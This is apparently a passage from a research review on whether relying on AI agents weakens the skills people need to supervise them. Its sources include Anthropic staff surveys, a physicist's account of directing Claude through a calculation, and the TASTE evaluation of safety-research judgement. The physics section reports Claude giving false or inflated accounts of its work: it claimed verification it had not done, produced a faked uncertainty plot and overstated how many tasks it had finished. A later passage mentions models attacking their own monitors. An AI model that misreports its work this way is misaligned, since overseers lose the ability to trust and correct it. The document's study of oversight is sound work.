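People can learn from answers AI gives them, as the customer-service workers did. The system gave them finished replies, and those who followed it most closely retained the most. The replies were worth learning because customers often have similar problems, so a worker who remembers a good answer to one login problem can use it for another. A pupil can't reuse the answer to one fraction problem on the next and needs to learn the method. Similarly, a programmer who is given working Trio code doesn't learn from it how Trio code goes wrong.

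The customer-service workers also had to judge what the AI gave them. They used only a little over a third of its suggestions, so they were comparing them with their own ideas all day, and they could see how the customer responded. Someone who types "answer?" and copies the result does neither. The programmers who asked follow-up questions perhaps worked more like the customer-service workers.

Knowing the subject probably helps as well. A senior patent lawyer can learn from how an AI's draft differs from the one she would have written, while a junior may notice only that the draft is good. General experience doesn't seem to be enough, since veteran programmers also learned less about Trio when they had AI.

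What the studies measured may matter more than how long they lasted. The workers had months with the AI and the programmers had half an hour, but the junior lawyers had three months and still showed no average gain. The Trio quiz tested understanding, whereas a worker can handle customers faster by remembering good replies without understanding the product any better, so the same person could show both results.

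### A newcomer to alignment research

Nobody in these studies was learning to judge research, and nearly all the tests had right answers. Still, parts of a new alignment researcher's job resemble customer service, in that she can learn good practice from examples. If every AI agent she works with keeps its test data separate and repeats each experiment five times, she will probably come to expect both and notice when a paper does neither. She may learn such conventions faster from a good agent than from a busy colleague.

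The customer-service system spread the best workers' habits to beginners but did little for the best workers themselves. An agent may likewise bring a newcomer up to its own standard. But a reviewer is most useful when she catches what the agent missed, and she can't learn to do that from the agent's finished work. She probably still has to run some experiments herself, though she could ask an AI system to explain concepts as she works, as the programmers who asked only about concepts did.

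In the Trio experiment, those programmers took two and a half minutes longer than the ones who delegated everything to the AI. In a laboratory, the same work could take a researcher a week and an agent one night, so she would be under much more pressure to delegate than anyone in the experiment.

If a newcomer who works with an agent fails to learn, her supervisor may not notice. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew little about web programming built games as good as those of students who knew a lot, when they had the agent. The difference appeared only when they had to answer questions about the code. The newcomer may not notice either, since Turkish pupils who did worse after using a chatbot did not think they had learned less. A laboratory that promotes newcomers for the work they produce with agents would know very little about which of them could one day review that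 work.

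## What Anthropic's own engineers and researchers report

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December 2025, includes what the company's staff say delegation is doing to their own skills. It draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts from February and August of staff working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Their work is much closer to alignment research than that of pilots or doctors, and some of the transcripts come from the company's alignment and safety team.

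### How much they delegated

On average, staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, compared with 28 percent a year earlier. More than half used it for debugging every day. But more than half also said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work, though they may have differed on whether that included work that still needs a quick check.

Anthropic's engineers and researchers mostly delegated work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and many moved on to harder tasks as they came to trust Claude. One engineer compared this growing trust to his use of Google Maps. He had once used it only on unfamiliar routes, but now followed it even on his daily commute, trusting that it had checked all the options. This is closer to automation bias than to lost skill, since he may still be able to find the way himself.

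The transcripts confirm that people stepped in less. Between February and August 2025, the average transcript's longest run of consecutive tool calls (actions such as editing a file or running a command) rose from 9.8 to 21.2. The average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became more complex.

In the interviews, people consistently said they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves. Yet the share of Claude Code use that went to designing or planning code rose from 1 to 10 percent. This is a share of Claude's work, so the rise doesn't prove that people were planning less themselves. But many staff did describe the boundary between what they delegate and what they keep as a "moving target".

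### The paradox of supervision

Several employees raised a problem that Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. One employee was less concerned about losing their own skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely: "I worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem."

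This is a milder version of Bainbridge's argument, because Anthropic's staff in 2025 could still often see where Claude had gone wrong. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer, and only someone with experience would have recognised the danger.

Staff also described how they used to get that experience. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated documentation and code, and learns how the whole system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this. Another employee said they used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details instantly in conversation, but now had to ask the AI.

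The researcher with the deception experiment could lose the same kind of learning. If she investigates a strange score herself, she may read fifty conversations and discover along the way that the grader counts refusals as honest answers. If an agent finds and fixes the bug behind it, she gets a correct number but never learns how the grader treats refusals.

Newcomers may lose more skill than experienced engineers. One senior engineer felt fairly safe because he had learned to program "the hard way" and usually knew what the answer should look like, but he thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving. Another was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but said they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

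### Staff who are not worried

Other employees saw little to fear. One admitted to "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but thought the skills could come back if needed. That is a reasonable view of writing code, because a programmer who has forgotten how finds out as soon as she tries. But a reviewer who has forgotten how to spot a leaked test set gets no such signal, so she may not know she needs to relearn it.

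Another employee had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. The alignment and safety team's transcripts are partly consistent with this. The team was one of the two that used Claude Code most for front-end development, often to visualize its data. Few researchers would mind forgetting how to write plotting code, but they would still need to notice when a chart leaves out the conversations that the grader could not classify.

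Some staff pointed out that programming has moved to higher levels before. Programmers used to manage memory by hand, and modern languages now do it automatically. One engineer was glad to have learned the old techniques but preferred to think about what the code was for. Another agreed with the comparison but noted that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory.

The comparison works less well for research review. A programming language has fixed rules, so programmers seldom need to check how it handles memory. An instruction like "Find out whether this training method reduces deception" could lead to many different experiments, and an agent can choose a bad one.

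Some employees also thought that AI was improving their skills. One said that using it still made them think problems through carefully, and that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. This is plausible for people who already know their subject, like the senior patent lawyers who did better on a later task after working with AI. Another employee rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was. But as long as people are expected to catch the agents' mistakes, reviewers will need their old knowledge even if nobody writes code by hand again.

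### Why the study cannot show that skill fell

The worries about skill come from Anthropic's interviews with 53 people. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them shared these worries, so the interviews don't show whether most staff feel their skills slipping. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, had no question about whether people's skills had changed. Anthropic also did not test anyone's ability, unlike Shen and Tamkin, who later used a quiz.

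The sample may not represent the company either. Sixty-eight people answered an open invitation on the company's internal chat, and another 64 responded out of the 207 Anthropic contacted directly. Anthropic then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to take part.

Respondents also had to give their names. Anthropic warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because they work for the company that makes it. Named employees may also hesitate to admit that they can no longer do part of their job. But they could also overstate their concern about oversight, since that concern is respectable at a company that talks a great deal about AI safety.

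Even the figures on use are rough. Respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so a rise from 41 to 59 percent would not have shown up. They also estimated their use a year earlier from memory. Respondents reported whether they did more research or more engineering, but the published averages combine the two groups. This matters because an engineer's experience of debugging a product may be weak evidence about a researcher's ability to judge an experiment.

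### Whether people notice their own decline

An anonymous survey of all the staff would still depend on people knowing how good they are. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) explains why experts might not notice that they are getting worse. Someone who stops doing a job knows that she is out of practice. But a surgeon who operates every day with an AI assistant still sees her operations go well, so she has little reason to wonder how she would do alone.

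Macnamara and her colleagues also describe an illusion in which people believe they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the AI offered. This would make errors of omission harder to notice. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* uses the term "autopilot performance" for a similar pattern, in which learners using AI produce work that looks good but learn little.

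These are reasons to expect a blind spot, but they don't measure one. Macnamara and colleagues collected no new data, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Part of their argument relies on Casner's study of pilots, which had no earlier scores for comparison.

There is better evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned whether 16 developers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks, in projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

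The developers reported the time for each task themselves and still misjudged how AI had affected their speed. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't see directly what difference it had made. A reviewer has the same difficulty, because she can't see how many errors she would have caught in the same paper three years earlier. Skill is probably harder to judge than speed, since people can at least time themselves, but Becker and colleagues did not test that.

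The slowdown METR found in its first study is probably out of date. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new ones, though neither estimate clearly differs from zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A lab that tries to measure how well its researchers work without AI may meet the same resistance.

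People's estimates of their gains also depend heavily on what they are asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the developers' mistake, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for the bias or overcorrected.

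### What has changed since August 2025

When Anthropic surveyed its staff in August 2025, its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are far weaker than today's. Most of the staff who worried about losing practice were still getting plenty of it. Staff now delegate much more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, their interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months.

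People can step in less often and still pay as much attention. Among Claude Code users in general, the most experienced let Claude act without approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share for newer users. But they also interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but the rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

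Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support to the employees who think coding skill matters less now. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users who seemed to be novices at the task met a strict standard of success in 15 percent of sessions, while those with at least intermediate knowledge met it in 28 to 33 percent. A background in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent.

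So a researcher who knows her subject well may be able to direct an agent without being much of a programmer. These results don't show whether she can catch its mistakes. Claude judged expertise and success from the transcripts, and its evidence of success included passing tests and the user's approval. A session could therefore count as a success even if it contained a serious error that nobody noticed.

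*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Anthropic's follow-up study of October 2026, reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is the study's most reassuring figure, but it has the same problem. Engineers reverse only the mistakes they find, so if they caught a smaller share of mistakes, the agents' code would look better. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less encouraging figures from outside Anthropic. Among 22,000 developers, individual output rose with AI, but bugs per developer and incidents per code change rose several times faster.

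The follow-up study also found that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, though Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing because Anthropic was expected to go public soon.

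More recent first-hand accounts are anecdotal and mixed. According to TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away*, Anthropic engineer Addy Osmani wrote that nothing in his daily work now forces him to think critically and that unused skills will disappear, probably faster than people expect. He still supports using coding agents. Jan Leike, of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic about people's ability to follow the AI's work.

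Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers now give more weight to autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and the ability to carry out the work. For now, the managers can hire people who developed their judgement by doing that work.

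## A physicist who supervised Claude through a calculation

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, developed his judgement long before AI could do any of his work. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he used it to supervise Claude Opus 4.5 through a research project in theoretical physics. His account, *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers one person and one paper. But he lists the mistakes he found, and readers can work out what he had to know to find several of them.

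When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter and try to predict how often each value will occur. At a kink in the predicted curve called the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations fail and give nonsensical results. Schwartz wanted to fix the prediction there. It was the sort of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear goal, and he was confident he could solve it himself.

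Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions. He did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he did pass on work by two other AI models, GPT and Gemini. When he asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, they all failed, so he had them draw up a plan of 102 tasks. In three days Claude completed 65 of these and wrote a 20-page draft. The finished paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. He thinks it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

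### What he caught and what he had to know

Catching some of the mistakes took only careful reading. Claude reported that it was ready for the second stage of the plan after doing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. Later, when Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas matched a standard expansion, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Anyone who compared these documents with the paper could have noticed the mismatch, even without knowing what the coefficients meant.

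A faked plot was harder to recognise. Schwartz had asked Claude for a band around the predicted curve to show its uncertainty, and had told it to include three sources of uncertainty in the standard way. Claude dropped one because the variations looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as a physicist would hope, and Schwartz later called it "too good". Physicists who have made many rough plots themselves probably find it easier to distrust one that looks this good.

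The most serious error was in the formula that everything else in the paper depended on. This formula splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked natural, and Schwartz missed the problem at first. He spent hours making sure there was an error, then told Claude in two sentences which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new one. He could hardly have confirmed the error without being able to derive much of the formula himself.

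He also had to tell Claude which checks to run. Physicists have standard ones for this kind of calculation, such as comparing the result with simpler calculations in cases where the two should agree. Each check exposed mistakes. Once Schwartz had named a check, Claude took about five minutes to run it, while a student who didn't know the checks might have needed two weeks for each.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong, and when all three models agreed, they were usually right. But he found a few cases in which all three had missed terms. A supervisor who relied on their agreement would have published those mistakes.

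This case doesn't show what share of the errors Schwartz caught, because nobody planted errors in the paper and nobody knows how many he missed. He also had help that an alignment researcher often lacks, because a new calculation in physics has to agree with established results in certain cases. If an agent took a measure of honesty that worked on short chats and applied it to a model that works alone for days, the error would be much like Claude's borrowed formula, but the researcher might have no standard check that could expose it.

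Models have improved a great deal since then. *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on nine statistical genetics projects of the kind that new doctoral students take on. It reports that the models needed about 15 minutes per project and that every result would have been impressive from a student after one or two months. The models sometimes took shortcuts that departed from the instructions but made no egregious fabrications. They were much worse at judging the results than at producing them. When each model compared the two solutions to every project, GPT-5.5 preferred its own in seven of nine cases and Opus 4.7 in eight.

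Both of those models now have stronger successors, so Schwartz's experience is a poor guide to how often today's models make such mistakes. It still shows which kinds of knowledge help a person catch which kinds of mistake.

### Alice and Bob

Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks Schwartz's supervision was the most important part of the experiment. "The supervision is the physics", he writes in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026). He argues that Schwartz could catch Claude's errors because he had spent years doing the tedious work he was now delegating, and that if a beginner had been in charge, the paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known.

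Karamanis asks readers to imagine two doctoral students in astrophysics, Alice and Bob. Their supervisor gives each a project that would take an experienced researcher a month or two and should take a student a year. Alice reads papers with a pencil in hand, gets confused, writes bad code and fixes it. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, explain the methods, debug the code and write the article. Their questions at the weekly meetings sound alike, and each publishes one solid, correct paper. But Alice can now look at a plot and see that the scale is wrong before she checks, while Bob without the agent is no more capable than a first-year student.

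The story about Bob is invented. His paper is correct even though he could not have corrected any mistakes in it, so his agent must be better than the one Schwartz used. The story becomes more realistic as agents improve.

People often tell Karamanis to wait for models that don't fake plots. He replies that stronger models will only widen the range of problems a supervised agent can tackle, and that the supervisor will still need to know what the answer should look like. That doesn't necessarily hold for a calculation or a proof, where a model may become more reliable than any person who checks it. His argument is more convincing for fuzzy tasks, where somebody has to decide whether the experiment answered the right question.

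Karamanis builds on David Hogg's white paper *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026). Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, says that nobody becomes an astrophysicist by reading, taking classes, or even repeating famous measurements. Students have to do something new and write it up. He also insists that students should be given work because they will benefit from it, and never merely because the work needs doing. He opposes two extreme policies: letting AI take over the field, which would end astrophysics as a human activity, and banning AI, which would turn astrophysicists into police.

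Hogg's argument only partly applies to alignment research. He says that people matter more than results in astrophysics because nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. A great deal may depend on whether an AI system is safe, so a laboratory has a strong reason to use whatever gets the best answer. Hogg allows that there may be room for debate in sciences whose results can help people. His claim about how researchers learn still applies to alignment research, because it doesn't depend on what the results are for.

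### The projects that used to train beginners

Schwartz gives beginners well-defined projects with a known endpoint so that he can check their work and quickly put them back on track. The same features make a project easy to delegate to AI. He acknowledges that such "grunt work" is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and adds that handing it to Claude was a relief.

Students may also lose the chance to see how an idea becomes a research problem. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) points out that this happens when a professor tries out an idea on an AI system instead of giving it to a student. If research can move forward without students, involving them becomes mentorship that a professor has to choose despite the delay.

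Some professors already feel this temptation. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, learned to code and to supervise students before AI arrived. He says in *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) that he could turn many of his discussions with students into prompts and get results much faster. He had not wanted to say so the day before because students were in the room.

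Part of this problem predates AI. In *Large language models are not the problem*, Peiris (2026) replies to Hogg that professors with large grants were already taking on more students than they could train properly, and that many of those students learned to carry out instructions without learning to think. She agrees that people can acquire some skills only by doing. But a student who runs an existing analysis on another dataset may learn little from it, with or without AI. A laboratory that wants to train reviewers would have to work out which junior tasks teach something. Karamanis doubts that anyone can do this in advance, because a researcher may discover only years later which afternoon of debugging was valuable.

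### What Bob may have learned

Bob's year may not have been wasted. If he got a valid result out of an agent that fakes plots and invents coefficients, he must have supervised it with some skill. By the end he may know when agents skip steps, how to divide a task so that they don't, and which of their claims to check twice. If agents do the calculations for the rest of his career, he will need these skills every day, and Alice may have spent a year learning to do work she won't be asked to do again.

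Some of what Schwartz learned about managing Claude supports this. Claude tended to stop looking after finding one error, so he kept telling it to check again until it found nothing new. He also had it keep a separate file for each task, because it worked better from notes it could look up. A student could learn both habits without knowing any quantum field theory.

Supervisors can also teach students to be suspicious of AI. Dementia Researcher's *Don't let your students use AI as a ghostwriter* describes a laboratory head who asks students how many rounds with a chatbot they needed to spot its logical mistakes, and which of their insights went beyond its output. The laboratory head credits this approach with several new findings in six months. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one group with no comparison.

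A correct paper does not prove that Bob made it correct, because the agent may have been right from the start or the supervisor's weekly comments may have fixed its mistakes. Bob's general habits also would not have been enough for Schwartz's project. Repeated requests to check again did not uncover the borrowed formula, and a vote among models would have failed on the calculations that all three got wrong. A Boston University article on public health research calls reviewing the most important skill in using AI, but concludes that students still need hands-on experience designing studies and reasoning about statistics.

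József Vass (2026), in *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them*, which he wrote with Claude, proposes testing students' understanding, for example in a demanding oral examination. He thinks the supply of future supervisors is a real problem but no reason to slow down today's experts. He would admit to graduate school only students who can tell when Claude is inventing coefficients. This moves the training to an earlier stage, but he doesn't explain how it should happen. Vass also says he would ban AI before the end of the doctorate if anyone could enforce the ban, so he and Karamanis disagree less about how people learn than their papers' titles suggest.

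An oral examination would show whether Bob understands his own paper. To test whether he can review papers, the examiners would have to give him and Alice the same new agent-written paper containing several kinds of planted errors. Bob might well be better at noticing when the agent falsely claims to have verified something, and Alice at noticing a formula that belongs to a different problem.

### Does judging require doing?

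Karamanis's argument is a specific case of a much older claim, that only people who can do a thing can judge it. The usual argument for that claim relies on tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but can't fully put into words. An experienced physicist, for example, may feel that a term is wrong before she can say why. Much of what astronomers know about observing, handling data and organising a project never appears in the literature, Hogg notes, so someone who learned only by reading would miss it.

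Gymnastics offers a rough test of whether being able to do something makes people better at judging it, since some judges can perform the skills they score and others can't. When 58 judges rated a balance-beam skill on video, those who could do it themselves judged better. When 35 judges rated a vault skill in a similar test, being able to do it made no difference, but judges with a higher licence did better. *Judging Performance in Gymnastics* concludes that either experience of performing or a trained eye can help, so doing the work may not be the only way to become a good judge of it. Unlike a gymnastics judge, a research reviewer can also stop and ask how somebody did the work.

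Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, make the most developed case against the claim. They use "interactional expertise" to mean the understanding of a practice that someone gains by talking at length with the people who do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, even if the person could never do the work. They think experts' conversation is full of tacit knowledge, so a newcomer who takes part in it for years learns far more than someone who only reads papers. They warn that a clear written explanation can make readers feel that they understand a science when they don't. Anyone who reads an agent's polished write-up runs the same risk.

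Collins himself is the main example. He began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists. He could not do a calculation or help to build a detector. Then a physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered in writing. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that nine other physicists read the answers. Seven could not tell which respondent was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

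The rules of the test did not allow mathematical questions, so it did not cover the skill Schwartz needed for his hardest catch, when he worked through a derivation and saw that the formula did not fit. Collins also had to explain physics, whereas a reviewer has to find what is wrong with someone else's work.

An argument Collins had in 2000 is better evidence that he could review technical work. Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, told him that a 40-metre prototype had already shown low enough noise, and that the 4-kilometre detectors would gain the remaining sensitivity from their length. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration that the large detectors would need. It had not, and when Collins asked whether a new configuration could bring new noise, Barish said "Of course", though he thought hard work would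 solve this kind of noise and that it didn't threaten the project.

This is very close to asking whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one. Collins had never run an experiment in the field, but he based his case on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist.

### How Collins's judgement faded

By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he arranged a second test to see what he had lost. He and three groups of people answered eight new questions. Several sets of markers, including Collins, then scored the shuffled answers. The maximum score was 32 points.

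| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from Collins | Average score from two physicists in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 22 |
| Three other astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 18 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 18 |

The physicists still rated his answers almost as highly as those of their colleagues, but his ability to mark answers had declined more. He took points off two of the physicists' answers that he did not understand because he had lost touch with the field. He was sure that all the physicists were wrong about why a future detector should be underground. He later found that his own explanation had been correct ten years earlier and that physicists in the field had since changed their minds.

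A reviewer like this would reject sound work as well as miss mistakes. Collins's decline came after he stopped talking to physicists. Lack of hands-on practice can't explain it, because he had never done any physics.

Collins felt a greater loss in no longer knowing whom to believe. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that looked like a major discovery. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. In 2015, when the first detection of a gravitational wave set off a flurry of emails, Collins knew only about 20 of the 45 people writing them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He thought he could fill the technical gaps with a few phone calls, but getting to know the people again would take years.

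The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and the best of them had read papers in the field for review and policy committees, but as a group they scored only two points more than the social scientists. The two physicists from other fields who marked the answers could hardly tell the groups apart. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that an excellent researcher in one area may be a weak judge of work in a neighbouring one.

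Philosophers and sociologists disagree about how broadly the idea applies. Selinger and Mix object in *On interactional expertise* that it puts sociologists, activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. Ribeiro and Lima treat physical closeness to the practice as central. Collins and Evans (2016) reply in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that the meaning of such closeness is ambiguous. They add that people who spend more time around a practice usually hear more talk about it, so it is hard to tell whether the closeness or the talk taught them.

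### Editors, funders and managers

Many people judge kinds of research they no longer do or never did. Collins and Evans argue that peer review, grant committees and the management of technical projects would be impossible if judgement required doing exactly the same work. Schwartz's profession also depends on such judgement, since professors answer for calculations their students carried out.

However, most of these people once did similar work, and many get help from people who still do it, as when an editor sends a paper to active researchers for review. So editors are good evidence that people can keep judging work after they stop doing it, but only weak evidence that they could judge it without ever having done it. The existence of editors also doesn't show how well they judge. The astronomer with committee experience was in a group whose average answer was only a little above "unconvincing".

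Collins and Evans accept that interactional expertise depends on practitioners. A field's language stays accurate only while somebody is doing the work it describes. This matters for the later stages of the plan to automate alignment research. While some colleagues still run experiments, a reviewer can keep up by talking to them. If agents run all the experiments, she can only talk to the agents, and Claude told Schwartz that it had verified things it had not checked. Nobody has shown that a person can acquire or keep this kind of expertise by talking to AI systems.

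### How recently a reviewer needs to have done the work

A reviewer probably doesn't need hands-on experience to count finished tasks, compare a claim with the notes behind it, or notice that a plot has no labels. AI systems can also do many of these checks, so a reviewer who can do nothing else will add little.

Having done the work at least once seems to matter more for knowing which checks exist, what a normal result looks like and when a good result is suspicious. Schwartz needed all of this knowledge, and the experience of supervisors and editors suggests that it can last for years after someone stops doing the work. Collins acquired much of it without ever doing physics, but that took him nearly ten years of immersion, longer than a doctorate. A newcomer to alignment research would probably learn it much faster by running some experiments herself.

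A person can work through a result from the beginning, as Schwartz did with the formula, only if they still have the skill. It is unclear how much recent practice that takes. The pilots who no longer navigated by radio beacon made many mistakes when they had to do so, which suggests that some is needed. Schwartz may become a test case. He now does all his research with AI, usually on four or five projects at once, and has not compiled a program by hand in months. He still writes his papers himself because it helps him think.

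Knowledge of the current field goes out of date fastest, and old experience can't replace it. Schwartz had to work with Claude and read its output to learn that it would drop an inconvenient source of uncertainty. Decades of physics could not have taught him this, and he will have to learn the habits of Claude's successors by working with them too. In alignment research the models are also the subject of the experiments, so a senior researcher who has not read a current model's transcripts for a year may misjudge both the agent that did the work and the model it studied.

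## How well experts and AI models judge safety research today

Collins could tell how far his judgement had faded because he had answered similar questions years earlier, but alignment researchers have almost no earlier answers to compare against.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is the closest thing to a baseline. It had ten safety researchers judge research proposals, then tested whether AI models preferred the same ones. The name stands for The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, and "taste" is researchers' term for a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

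### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 project ideas that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have led to each idea, added some questions of their own, and kept 45. The model then wrote all of the proposals, three new ones for each question. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might invent and that testers had never thought of. One proposal for answering it was to measure whether a model attacks its monitoring system more successfully when it can observe that system from the inside.

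The judges' task was therefore close to the one people are supposed to keep late in the plan, when agents suggest research and people decide what deserves resources. The judges had worked in AI safety for six months to four years. Four judges scored each proposal from 1 (something a typical language model might produce) to 5 (something worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

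The two pairs never talked to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check whether one judge's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of people outside the conversation. Judges choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Judge's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
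| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, experienced researchers agreed no more often than expected by chance, and talking to a colleague did not increase agreement. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a judge was still strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17 percent of cases, one judge had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 21 percent, the judges weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In the largest group, 23 percent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in a new setting. Hands-on practice probably matters most for these expectations. A researcher who has tried a technique on three models has some grounds for her guess about a fourth. If she stops running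 experiments, her guesses will depend more and more on what AI agents tell her.

### What the 77 percent means

To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases: pairs of proposals that one judge had scored at least two points apart, and was strongly confident about both after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. That left 92 pairs.

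In most of these pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, so often no other judge had scored both. Baig and colleagues instead picked a random score for each proposal from the judges in the opposing pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the original judge's preference 77 percent of the time. In a stricter count of only the 50 pairs where another judge had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 percent, according to the LessWrong post on *TASTE*.

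Experts agreed 77 percent of the time when one of them saw a large difference between two proposals and felt sure about it. On an ordinary pair, they did no better than chance at predicting each other's judgments, so the 77 percent figure does not measure the general skill of safety researchers.

Agreement is also different from being right. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Suppose that each researcher picks the better proposal with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

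p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77,

which gives p of about 0.87. But if the judges learned the field from the same papers and overrate the same fashionable method, they could agree 77 percent of the time and be right much less often. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

The judges had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. More time would presumably have prevented some of the misreadings, but it might not have brought the judges closer to agreement on how well a technique would work, and it could even have revealed new disagreements. Ten minutes may be realistic for a first screening of agents' ideas, but it is too little for deciding whether to approve a safety assessment.

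The judges also saw plans rather than results. A person could be good at choosing projects and poor at finding flaws in an experiment, or the reverse. The researcher with the deception experiment needs the second skill, to notice that test conversations have leaked into the training data.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave the same 92 pairs to 19 AI models. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, narrowly better than chance. It scored 48 percent when it did little reasoning. The other models scored as low as 41 percent, and chance could explain all of their results.

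Some of the errors had simple causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also tended to favour whichever proposal best answered the question, although the instructions told both models and human judges not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far fewer than guessing would give. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A poor score on this test can therefore result from an odd reading of the task as well as from poor judgement about research.

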